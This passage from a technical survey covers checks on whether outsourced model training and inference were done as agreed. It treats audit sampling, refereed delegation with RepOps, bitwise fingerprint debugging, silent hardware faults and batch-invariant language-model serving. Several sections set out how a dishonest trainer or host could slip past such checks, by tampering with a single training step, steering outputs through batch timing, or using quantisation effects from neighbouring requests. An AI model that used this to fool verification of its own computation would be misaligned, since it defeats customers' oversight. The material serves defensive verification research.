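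Xia and colleagues, who also do not use a rounding log, require the auditor to have the same type of GPU and the same software, and they turn on deterministic kernels. They tested the method with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched bit for bit. For a 7-billion-weight model, training took 13% to 50% longer, almost entirely because of the deterministic kernels.

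A sample can miss an attack, however. Suppose a run has N steps, the trainer tampered with k of them, and the auditor picks s steps at random. The chance of picking at least one of the bad steps is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps and a sample of 10, the chance is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The auditor cannot count on noticing the damage in later steps. If the trainer tampers with step 51 and then follows the program exactly, step 52 is a correct calculation from the wrong weights. The auditor may do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because it also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the step it picked.

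Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual changes in the loss (the model's error on a batch) or in the weights. For an attack that quadrupled the learning rate in a few steps, this reduced the auditor's time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many steps the attack changed. For skipped updates, it increased the time by 38% because the skipped steps did not stand out. The researchers calculated the sample sizes for these comparisons using knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not have.

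Checking a sample of the steps suits a customer who wants to deter a company from cutting costs, since a company that skips half the steps will almost certainly fail the audit. Sampling is less suitable for detecting a deliberate attack on the model, which may require altering only one step. An auditor has to check every step to establish bitwise equivalence.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) return to a tolerance test in *OVIG*, arguing that exact repetition is hard to arrange when the trainer and the auditor have different GPUs. Their auditors compare gradients instead of weights, because steps such as clipping, which limits the size of an update, can hide the effects of tampering on the weights. They set the tolerance by measuring how much gradients from honest runs differ across ten GPUs.

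With the training setup unchanged, the test rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. When Su and colleagues reused a limit with other datasets, settings or GPUs, it rejected up to 1.1%. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. They claim to detect only departures from the agreed training that change the gradients by more than the limit. OVIG may be useful in practice, but it does not attempt bitwise equivalence.

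### The auditor has to see the secrets

Repeating a run conflicts with keeping it secret. To repeat the hospital's training job, an auditor needs the images and labels, the initial weights, the developer's program, the seed and any rounding log. The hospital and the developer wanted to keep most of these from the cloud operator, but an outside audit requires them to give them to another company. The hospital could do the audit itself if it had enough GPUs, but it would then see the developer's program.

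Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a company offers fine-tuning of a model with secret weights, their method works only with auditors the company is willing to show the weights to. Su and colleagues state that OVIG does not keep data private during a dispute. Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor is allowed to inspect the model, the checkpoints and the batches it needs. Gensyn avoids the conflict by publishing everything, which a hospital cannot do with its patients' images.

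Publishing only hashes would not help, because the auditor still has to repeat the training to produce its own.

Checking a sample may not keep much of the data secret either. Jia and colleagues suggest that a trainer with private data reveal only the examples that the verifier asks for. They estimate the share of the data that the verifier will eventually see as

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

where E is the number of epochs, S is the number of steps in each epoch, and the verifier checks Q stretches of k steps per epoch. Their own experiments had 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the verifier checked one stretch of 12 steps in each epoch, it would repeat only 3% of the training but see about 99.8% of the images, because every epoch shuffles the same images into new batches.

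The alternative is to run the audit inside a TEE. The hospital and the developer would release their keys only after attestation, and would learn only whether the hashes match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin et al., 2026) presents a partial version of this, called AFTUNE. The provider runs the computation on ordinary accelerators and records hashes at the boundaries between blocks. The customer then picks some blocks for a TEE to recompute. This can keep the provider's model secret from the customer, but it does not hide the customer's data from the provider, whose accelerators process it unprotected.

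If the auditor uses a TEE, the hospital again depends on the hardware and attestation keys that the audit was supposed to make unnecessary. *Trusting What You Cannot See* acknowledges that a compromised TEE would undermine the guarantee. The audit can still add protection if it takes place in a different company's building, because a dishonest trainer would also have to corrupt the auditor's TEE to pass off a wrong model.

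The original training would also have to run in a TEE to keep the images secret from the trainer. A rounding log could help, because confidential mode can change which kernels a GPU uses and therefore the reduction order. The trainer would have to encrypt the log, since it depends on intermediate values that the hospital and the developer want to protect.

Adding auditors makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. If the hospital hires five auditors, a single honest one is enough to expose a wrong model, but the images can leak if any auditor is dishonest or any TEE is broken.

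## Verde: the same arithmetic on every GPU

In the audits described so far, one company trains the model and another checks its work. *Verde* proposes giving all the companies the same role. The client gives the same job to several providers and gets the right answer if at least one is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for programs on ordinary processors, and *Verde* adapts it to neural networks.

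### One job for several providers

Suppose the hospital sends its training job to three cloud companies, and each returns a hash of the final weights. If the hashes match, the hospital accepts the model. If they differ, a majority vote could pick the wrong result, because two companies that had taken the same shortcut would outvote the honest third. Refereed delegation instead uses a referee to find out who made the mistake. The referee has to be honest but needs very little computing power, so the hospital can be the referee itself.

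An honest provider always wins such a dispute. If all the providers are dishonest and their answers differ, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the hospital never finds out. The hospital should therefore choose providers that are unlikely to collude or suffer the same faults, as they might if they all rented machines in one data centre.

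Like the earlier audits, the scheme does nothing for secrecy, because every provider and the referee need the training data and the initial weights.

### From a whole run to one operation

Suppose two companies each trained the model for 8,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, but one of them skipped the weight update at step 3,011. The referee finds this step in three rounds:

1. Both companies send the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The first seven match and the eighth differs, so the error is somewhere in steps 2,801 to 3,200.
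2. Both repeat those 400 steps from the seventh checkpoint and send a hash for every 20th step. The hashes for step 3,000 match, but those for step 3,020 differ.
3. Both repeat steps 3,001 to 3,020 and send a hash for each one. The first to differ is step 3,011.

The dishonest company can send false hashes, but there will always be a first step at which its claims depart from the honest company's.

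Each company repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the run. Saving 100 checkpoints at each level would reduce this to about 1% but take more storage. *Verde* estimates that storing the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100.

Repeating step 3,011 would require a machine big enough to train the model, so the referee instead examines the many operators that make up the step. An operator is a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication or the subtraction that updates the weights. Both companies list the operators in the same agreed order. For each one, they record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers).

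The companies send the referee a hash of each record. The referee finds the first one that differs and asks both companies for the full record. What it does next depends on the difference:

| First difference in the records | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operator or its connections | It checks the client's description of the model |
| The hash of an input | It checks the checkpoint or earlier operator that supplied the input, on which both companies agree |
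| The hash of an output | It gets the inputs from the companies and runs the operator itself |

If the dishonest company left the weight update out of its list, the referee would notice the missing operator. If the company claimed that the update had left the weights unchanged, the referee could disprove this by doing the subtraction. The company cannot change its records between rounds, because the checkpoint hash it sent earlier is the root of a Merkle tree built from them.

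Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also break a large operator into smaller ones. In most language models, the largest operator is a matrix multiplication that splits into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

All of this depends on honest companies getting identical bits. If two honest companies used different GPUs with different reduction orders, their results would round differently, their hashes would differ, and the referee would wrongly find one of them at fault.

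### A fixed order for every sum

The Verde team built the RepOps library to prevent such disagreements between honest companies. For a matrix product C = AB, each entry is a sum:

C_ij = A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j + … + A_iK B_Kj

A GPU can compute the entries of C in any order, or all at once, because no entry depends on another. Only the order of the additions within an entry affects its rounding. RepOps computes the entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one at a time, from first to last.

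Suppose a row of A contains 16,777,216, 1 and 1, and a column of B contains three ones. As in the earlier FP32 example, a GPU gets 16,777,216 if it adds the terms from first to last and 16,777,218 if it adds the last two first. RepOps always gives 16,777,216, which is less accurate in this case, but every honest provider gets the same answer.

RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. For random numbers, it uses the repeatable generators already in PyTorch and CUDA.

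Adding terms one at a time is slower because a GPU would normally split a long sum among several threads. The slowdown is smaller for large matrices. A 1,024 by 1,024 product has more than a million entries, which is enough separate work to keep a GPU busy. A 256 by 256 product has only 65,536, and RepOps took about 200% longer than PyTorch to compute it. For large matrices, RepOps took about 35% longer on NVIDIA's T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on the RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a figure of under 30%, which does not match these measurements.

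The team also measured the extra time for whole models:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

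DistilBERT does badly partly because it is small and partly because it uses several operators that the team had not optimised. The T4 seems to do poorly with Llama because it has limited memory.

These percentages probably understate the overhead of switching to RepOps, because they compare it with PyTorch in FP32, while many developers train in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. The 2025 version of RepOps supports only FP32, because it needs every GPU to follow the same rounding standard, and fewer GPUs follow one for 16-bit arithmetic. That version also worked on only one GPU per provider, a limit that Gensyn has since overcome in its OPEN-1B run.

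The client also pays at least two providers for the same work. *Verde* puts the total at less than ten times the cost of running the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

### A shared order or a copied one

RepOps and the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues both produce identical bits on different GPUs. The auditor uses the log to copy one trainer's rounding, whereas with RepOps the client fixes the order of arithmetic operations in advance and every honest party follows it.

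This difference matters when the parties do not trust one another. Writing the log gives a trainer some control over the final weights, but with RepOps the job specifies the reduction order, so no provider can influence it. RepOps also lets providers work at the same time without communicating. With logs, one provider would have to go first and the others would have to copy its rounding, which would be awkward when any of them might be dishonest.

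*Verde* also points out that nothing guarantees that the differences between GPUs will stay small enough for the log to work. RepOps relies on the more basic assumption that all the GPUs round each addition and multiplication the same way. It also avoids storing and sending a log, which grows with every training step.

However, someone has to rewrite every operator for RepOps, and the new version will usually be slower than the manufacturer's. With RepOps, training the smaller Llama model on an A100 took 1.67 times as long. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for a trainer keeping a log, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and GPUs. The Verde team argues that training in lower precision would make up for the slowdown, but its library did not yet support that.

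### Comparing bits to find bugs

Identical bits are useful to engineers even when there is no attacker. If training on thousands of GPUs starts to go wrong, the cause may be one faulty operation among millions, many steps earlier. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a tool for finding that operation. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses the tool on its own training runs.

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a second run that should compute the same model, perhaps with older software or different settings. It compares the inputs and outputs of operations that both runs must perform, such as a normalisation layer. Saving every tensor in full would make training about 3,000 times slower, so OpGuard saves a 32-bit fingerprint of each one.

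To make the fingerprint, the GPU divides the tensor into 32-bit words and combines them with XOR. Each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the words have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. With 4-bit words, for example:

0110 XOR 0011 XOR 1000 = 1101

If a fault changes the first word to 0111, the fingerprint becomes 1100. Changing a single bit always changes the fingerprint, and random damage to a tensor leaves it unchanged in about one in 4 billion cases.

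The two lists of fingerprints rarely line up exactly, because one version of the software may merge two operations or run them in a different order. OpGuard first pairs the entries that belong to the same operation. Let S_i be the tensor at the i-th pair in the suspect run and R_i the corresponding tensor in the other run. OpGuard then finds the largest p for which

S_1 = R_1, S_2 = R_2, …, S_p = R_p

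These p pairs are the longest matching prefix, and pair p + 1 is the first mismatch. Engineers start looking there because later differences may be consequences of it. Verde's referee looks for the first differing operator for the same reason.

A mismatch is informative only if harmless differences are absent. OpGuard fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels in standard libraries, and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It does not control thread timing in custom kernels, and Zhou and colleagues count any change in the bits caused by that timing as a bug.

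ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. Its usual mode made training 25% to 44% slower, and checking every operation made it 78% to 94% slower. Engineers used it on 20 failures they had been unable to explain by simpler means and found the cause of all 20.

One of these failures occurred in a run on about a thousand GPUs. An alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. The cause was a PyTorch kernel that occasionally corrupted a few numbers when its threads ran in certain orders. At the first affected step, the loss had changed by only about 0.00001. The bug had been in the kernel for seven years. The engineers estimated that diagnosing it with OpGuard took 15 minutes.

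Another bug set one of the optimiser's stored values to zero when training resumed from a checkpoint. A bug like that would also break bitwise equivalence in a system such as ITX.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the tool with a tolerance instead of exact equality. When they removed the controls on randomness and ignored differences of up to 0.001, the tool pointed to the same operation as before in only 7 of the 20 cases. A tolerance large enough to hide rounding noise can also hide the beginning of a real error.

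OpGuard shows that exact comparison is practical in large commercial training runs, but its XOR fingerprint would not work as a security check. An attacker could flip the same bit in two words, or swap two rows of a tensor, without changing the fingerprint. Verde uses cryptographic hashes, so an attacker cannot feasibly find a change that leaves the hash the same.

Making training runs repeatable need not slow them down much. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. The company wrote its own deterministic versions of some kernels. ReplayAudit's deterministic kernels slowed training far more. Still, ByteDance's result suggests that much of RepOps' slowdown comes from making different types of GPU produce the same results, which a company comparing identical machines does not need to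 do.

### When an honest machine computes the wrong answer

OpGuard was meant to find software bugs, but a version that ByteDance runs continuously also found 21 machines with faulty hardware. All of them had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Hardware with this kind of fault produces wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such faults during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The search found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, and the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed.

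That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Other companies' figures are similar. According to Zheng and colleagues, Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed 1.4% of those failures to silent corruption, or roughly one every eight days. Google observed an incident every one to two weeks in clusters of its own accelerators.

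The true rates may be higher, because Lei and colleagues checked only some of the operations and silent faults are easy to miss. The three ByteDance papers may count some of the same incidents, so their totals should not be added.

A small customer faces much less risk. If the hospital trained on eight GPUs for a week, it would use 1,344 GPU-hours. At the average rate found by Lei and colleagues, it would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of an incident. But the faults are concentrated in a few defective GPUs, so most customers would have no trouble, while one who rented a defective GPU could get wrong results repeatedly.

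Finding a defective GPU is difficult because it may not fail every time. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs by repeating the same work that had exposed each fault. Some gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. About 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after the GPU entered service, so testing new hardware is not enough. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

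The errors can also be large. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication 920,000 times and got three different wrong values for a number that should have been about −8.58 × 10²⁰. One was close to zero, one was large with the wrong sign, and one was infinity.

These faults complicate the idea of a reference run. Vaswani and colleagues define it as a run with no attacker, but a defective GPU could still produce wrong weights in such a run, possibly different ones each time. Bitwise equivalence makes sense only if the reference run is the one that correctly working hardware would perform, and under that definition an honest provider with a defective GPU fails the test.

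In a Verde dispute, the referee can prove that a provider's answer is wrong, but not that the provider cheated. Repeating the work wouldn't settle this, because if the GPU gives the right answer the second time, the first error may have come from either an intermittent fault or tampering. A single wrong number looks more like a fault than a skipped weight update does, but an attacker could change a single number on purpose. A contract with heavy penalties for any mismatch would therefore sometimes punish honest providers, but if it excused hardware faults, dishonest providers could claim that a fault caused the error.

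Faults also weaken Verde's guarantee that one honest provider is enough. Suppose the hospital hires two honest companies, and a fault corrupts one company's run at step 100 and the other's at step 5,000. The referee finds the first difference at step 100, rejects the first company's model and accepts the second's, which is also wrong. The guarantee therefore requires one honest provider whose hardware made no errors. A third provider would help if its run were correct, because the referee would accept its answer over both of the others.

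Attestation does not reveal these faults. Zheng and colleagues found that the status registers, error counters and temperatures of defective GPUs looked the same as those of healthy ones. A confidential GPU could therefore produce a correct attestation report and wrong weights. Recomputing the work on a different GPU and comparing the results would expose the error, so recomputation is useful even to a customer who trusts the cloud operator completely.

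A provider can also look for faults before it returns a model. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. Lei and colleagues' AEGIS system compares fingerprints of the two results, and this kind of check found 12 of the 18 incidents. For the others, it used checksums on a sample of the large matrix operations and repeated suspicious calculations. Together, these checks slowed training by 0.86%.

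AEGIS also raised an alarm when the hardware was working correctly. A bug in the training software made a kernel write outside its assigned memory, which changed a result between the first calculation and the second. A mismatch can therefore come from a software bug as well as a hardware fault, a different reduction order or an attack.

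## Serving a language model so that other users' requests do not change the answer

Rounding also complicates result equivalence, even on a single GPU that works correctly and always runs the same software. Suppose the hospital sends the same prompt to a language model twice, with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. On most services the two answers may differ, even though they should be identical.

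### From a busy server to a different answer

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, let requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The batch size therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how batch size affects the arithmetic. If the batch contains one row, the kernel splits it between two cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each core can take whole rows and add the numbers in each from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. As in the earlier FP32 example, the two groupings can round to different totals.

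Such differences pass through the model's layers to the logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16. If the two highest scores are about that close, a rounding difference can swap them, and the text may then differ from that token on.

Thinking Machines measured the effect in September 2025 with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion parameters. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

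All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Server load can change whether a model's answer is correct. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With SGLang's standard settings, load changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points across the load levels, so an accuracy test would have missed most of these changes.

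### Making the kernels batch-invariant

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives a formal definition of batch invariance. Suppose an input x is at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′. A kernel K is batch-invariant if, for every such pair of batches,

K(B)_i = K(B′)_j

with every bit equal. The size of the batch, its other contents and the position of x must all make no difference.

Thinking Machines wrote new kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

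**Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each list to one core, which adds up all its squares. When there are fewer lists than cores, an ordinary kernel may split a list among several cores, which changes the reduction order. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the extra cores idle, which adds little time because a small batch finishes quickly.

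**Matrix multiplication** divides its result into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 result has 64 tiles of 128 by 128, but an H100 has 132 cores. To use them all, an ordinary library may split each sum across several cores (split-K). For small batches, it may also switch to a different matrix instruction, which adds the terms in a different order. To avoid these changes, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every batch size.

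**Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. To avoid recomputing this information for each new token, the server stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, in a key-value (KV) cache. The sums in attention have more terms as the text gets longer, and how those terms are grouped can depend on how much of the text is already in the cache.

Suppose a kernel processes 128 tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, and the kernel handles the two groups separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With nothing in the cache it uses four blocks, so it groups the numbers differently. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so that the kernel always reads them in the same layout.

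A split KV cache is the hardest case. While the model generates an answer, each request usually adds only one token at a time, which gives the GPU little work to share among its cores. Even a single request may have a very long cache to add up, so leaving cores idle would be too slow. The kernel therefore has to split that sum, and ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces that will keep the GPU busy. A cache of 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busier one.

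Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of each piece. With a size of 256, the same cache always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Fixing the number of pieces would not have been enough, because their boundaries would still move with the number of tokens the server processed together.

When the server processes a long prompt in several parts, it must cut the prompt at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens. If the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, the first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. The cut would fall inside the second prompt's second 2,048-token piece, and its position would depend on the length of the first prompt. In its deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the piece size.

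### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The percentages below follow from their timings:

| Version of vLLM | Time | Extra time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 s | – | – |
| Batch-invariant, first version | 55 s | 112% | 53% |
| Batch-invariant, improved attention | 42 s | 62% | 38% |

Cankaya attributes a throughput loss of about 20% to this work. That figure probably comes from Thinking Machines, who report it only for their matrix-multiplication kernel compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. The best version in this test, which Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising, lowered the whole server's throughput by about 38%. LMSYS describe the same timings as a 61.5% slowdown, which is the extra time in the last row.

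Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS reported an average of 34% for SGLang with two of its attention kernels, but Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. On servers with four H100s, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. The gap was widest when the servers were overloaded.

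Several systems try to avoid this slowdown. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers change because the server chooses among kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine this choice before the service starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving. However, it needs tuning for the expected traffic, and one workload ran 4.17 times slower with settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic than with settings tuned for the right kind.

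Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch size stays the same. For one step with 32 requests, standard kernels took 19.4 milliseconds, batch-invariant kernels 88.4 and CoRun 32.6. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another way to save time, by making only selected requests deterministic through generating tokens quickly and then checking them.

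### DeepSeek's kernels for serving and training

The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into a family of much larger models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on these models, says their kernels keep training and inference aligned bit for bit.

For attention, DeepSeek assigns each sequence to one core instead of splitting its KV cache across several, as is usual. This can leave cores idle at the end of a round. For example, a GPU with 132 cores and 140 sequences would process 132 at once and then the remaining eight, leaving 124 cores idle. DeepSeek therefore uses a second kernel for the last group. It spreads each sequence over several cores but performs the additions in the same order as the first kernel, so both give the same bits.

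DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases. It says other optimisations let its matrix multiplication match or beat split-K in most major scenarios.

Training needed further changes because of atomic additions. When several cores contribute to the same gradient in attention, DeepSeek gives each core its own buffer and then adds the buffers in a fixed order. Its models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. In training, DeepSeek fixes the order of these tokens beforehand and keeps the GPUs' buffers separate, so that cores on different GPUs don't compete for places in the same buffer.

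DeepSeek claims "minimal" overhead for the kernels as a whole and "negligible" overhead for batch-invariant attention during text generation. It gives no timings, so these claims are hard to compare with the overhead measured on vLLM and SGLang. Its deterministic training supports bitwise equivalence, and its batch-invariant serving supports result equivalence.

### What vLLM and SGLang support

vLLM users can turn on batch invariance with one setting, though vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature a beta. It previously required an NVIDIA H100 or newer, but now works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama 3.1 series. It also works when several GPUs share a model, except for some unusual model sizes.

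According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its equivalent mode works with three attention kernels. It also supports temperatures above zero if the user gives each request a sampling seed. According to LMSYS, SGLang uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are distributed so that tokens are still sampled with the model's probabilities, but the same scores and seed always produce the same choice.

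These modes do not always work. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests where another request used certain other sampling settings, such as a temperature of zero.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs by comparing the full list of logits for the same prompt in different batches. They made 296 comparisons for each model, and the table shows how many matched bit for bit with an attention kernel called FlashAttention 3:

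| Serving mode | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |

One cause of the Gemma mismatches was that the software chose between kernel versions using a length limit for the whole batch. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. A customer should therefore check that the mode works with the service's exact model and settings.

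Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching do not change the logits. All 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models matched. The proofs still rely on the compiler and the GPU. They also do not show that the logits are correct, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

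### Influencing an answer through timing

Without batch invariance, an attacker who controls the host may be able to influence an answer without breaking into the TEE. The host carries the encrypted requests to the server, so it can delay some, release others together or add its own. This changes the batch size, which can determine which of several correctly computed answers the hospital receives. The attack is inferred from how servers work, and there is no known demonstration of it on a language-model service.

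The closest published result is by Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. They ran other work on a GPU to influence the order in which its threads added numbers, choosing that work so that a classifier reliably mislabeled unchanged inputs. Their attack relies on numbers being added in the order they arrive, whereas the timing attack would work by changing the batch size, even with deterministic kernels.

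The timing attack probably matters little for most requests. It can change the answer only where two tokens are almost tied, and the model could have given any of the resulting answers under some ordinary load. In the Feynman experiment, the attacker would have had at least 80 texts to choose from, but an attacker who could choose the sampling seed at a higher temperature would usually have far more. An image classifier's label would change only if the image were borderline.

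The attacker would also have to know which batch size leads to which answer. With an open model and the same type of GPU, it could test batch sizes in advance, but it would need the prompt, which the hospital encrypts, though it might guess a prompt that followed a standard form. It could also drop an encrypted answer whose length it did not like and wait for the hospital's software to resend the request, perhaps under a different load.

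The risk is greater when one token decides something important, such as a "yes" or "no" on whether a scan needs urgent review, or when an AI agent acts on its own output, since one changed token could lead to a different action. In Xin and colleagues' mathematics test, an attacker who could predict the effect of load might have been able to make Qwen give a wrong answer to some of the 33 problems on which its answer changed.

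In some services, the contents of other requests can also affect the answer. Dynamic quantisation stores numbers less precisely, on a scale that the server calculates as it runs. With per-tensor quantisation, one scale covers the whole batch. Suppose the largest number in the hospital's request is 12.7 and the format has 127 positive steps. Each step is then 0.1, and the server stores 0.34 as 0.3. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 127, each step becomes 1, and the server stores 0.34 as 0.

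*Quantamination* (2026) considers an attacker who places a request in the same batch as a victim's and uses this effect to learn about the victim's input. The attacker could also use it to alter the victim's answer, and an ordinary user could attempt this without controlling the host. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of neighbouring requests had no influence, so the problem depends on how the service quantises its numbers. Xin and colleagues say that batch-invariant serving in 8-bit floating point needs either a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

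### What the inference goal has to fix

On an ordinary server, result equivalence has no single reference answer, because the batch would have varied even without an attacker. The earlier formula for the answer to a request x, y = f(P, w, x, e), grouped the seed, the choice of kernels and the batch together as e. A formula adapted from Xin and colleagues separates them:

y = F(x, w, s, D, b)

For the reference run to have a single answer, the customer and the provider have to fix everything on the right apart from the request:

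- **The weights, w**, including the precision in which the server stores them.
- **The sampling seed, s**, along with the temperature and other sampling settings. The customer should choose the seed.
- **The deployment, D**, meaning the version of the serving software and its libraries, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model.
- **The batch history, b**, meaning the batch size at each step and any other effects of scheduling. The provider can either record it or make the service batch-invariant.

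If the service is batch-invariant, F gives the same answer for every b. A provider could include the batch-invariance setting in the configuration that the hardware measures. The hospital would then learn from the attestation report that the setting was on, but it would still need tests like those by Qin and colleagues to check that the setting worked for the model being served.

Recording b gives a weaker guarantee. It lets a verifier recompute the answer with the same batch sizes, which would expose a provider that had used a cheaper model. It would not expose a host that had manipulated the timing, because the record would accurately list the resulting batch sizes and the recomputed answer would match. The batch sizes also may not be enough to reproduce the answer. Where the server split the prompt and how much of it was already in the cache can also affect the rounding, and with per-tensor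 quantisation the verifier would need the other users' requests as well.

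## Recomputing inference from records: exact match or close match

A verifier with the right records can recompute an old answer and compare the result with what the provider sent. Two methods published in 2025 accept small numerical differences, because the verifier may have a different GPU or different software. Cankaya argues that with better records the verifier can require identical bits, even without a GPU.

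Checking an answer can be much faster than generating it. A verifier who has the finished text can run it through the model in a single pass instead of token by token, which uses the GPU more efficiently.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest numbers

Suppose the hospital pays a provider to run Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and suspects that the provider has replaced it with a cheaper one. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, propose that the provider save some of the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The hospital can then run the model on the prompt and the answer, and check that it gets similar numbers.

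The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest. Rounding affects large activations less, because a small activation is often the result of two much larger numbers almost cancelling.

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. For models that run in BF16, the hospital accepts a set of 128 if it meets three conditions:

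- No more than 38 of the exponents differ.
- Where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by no more than 10 steps on average.
- The median of those mantissa differences is no more than 8 steps.

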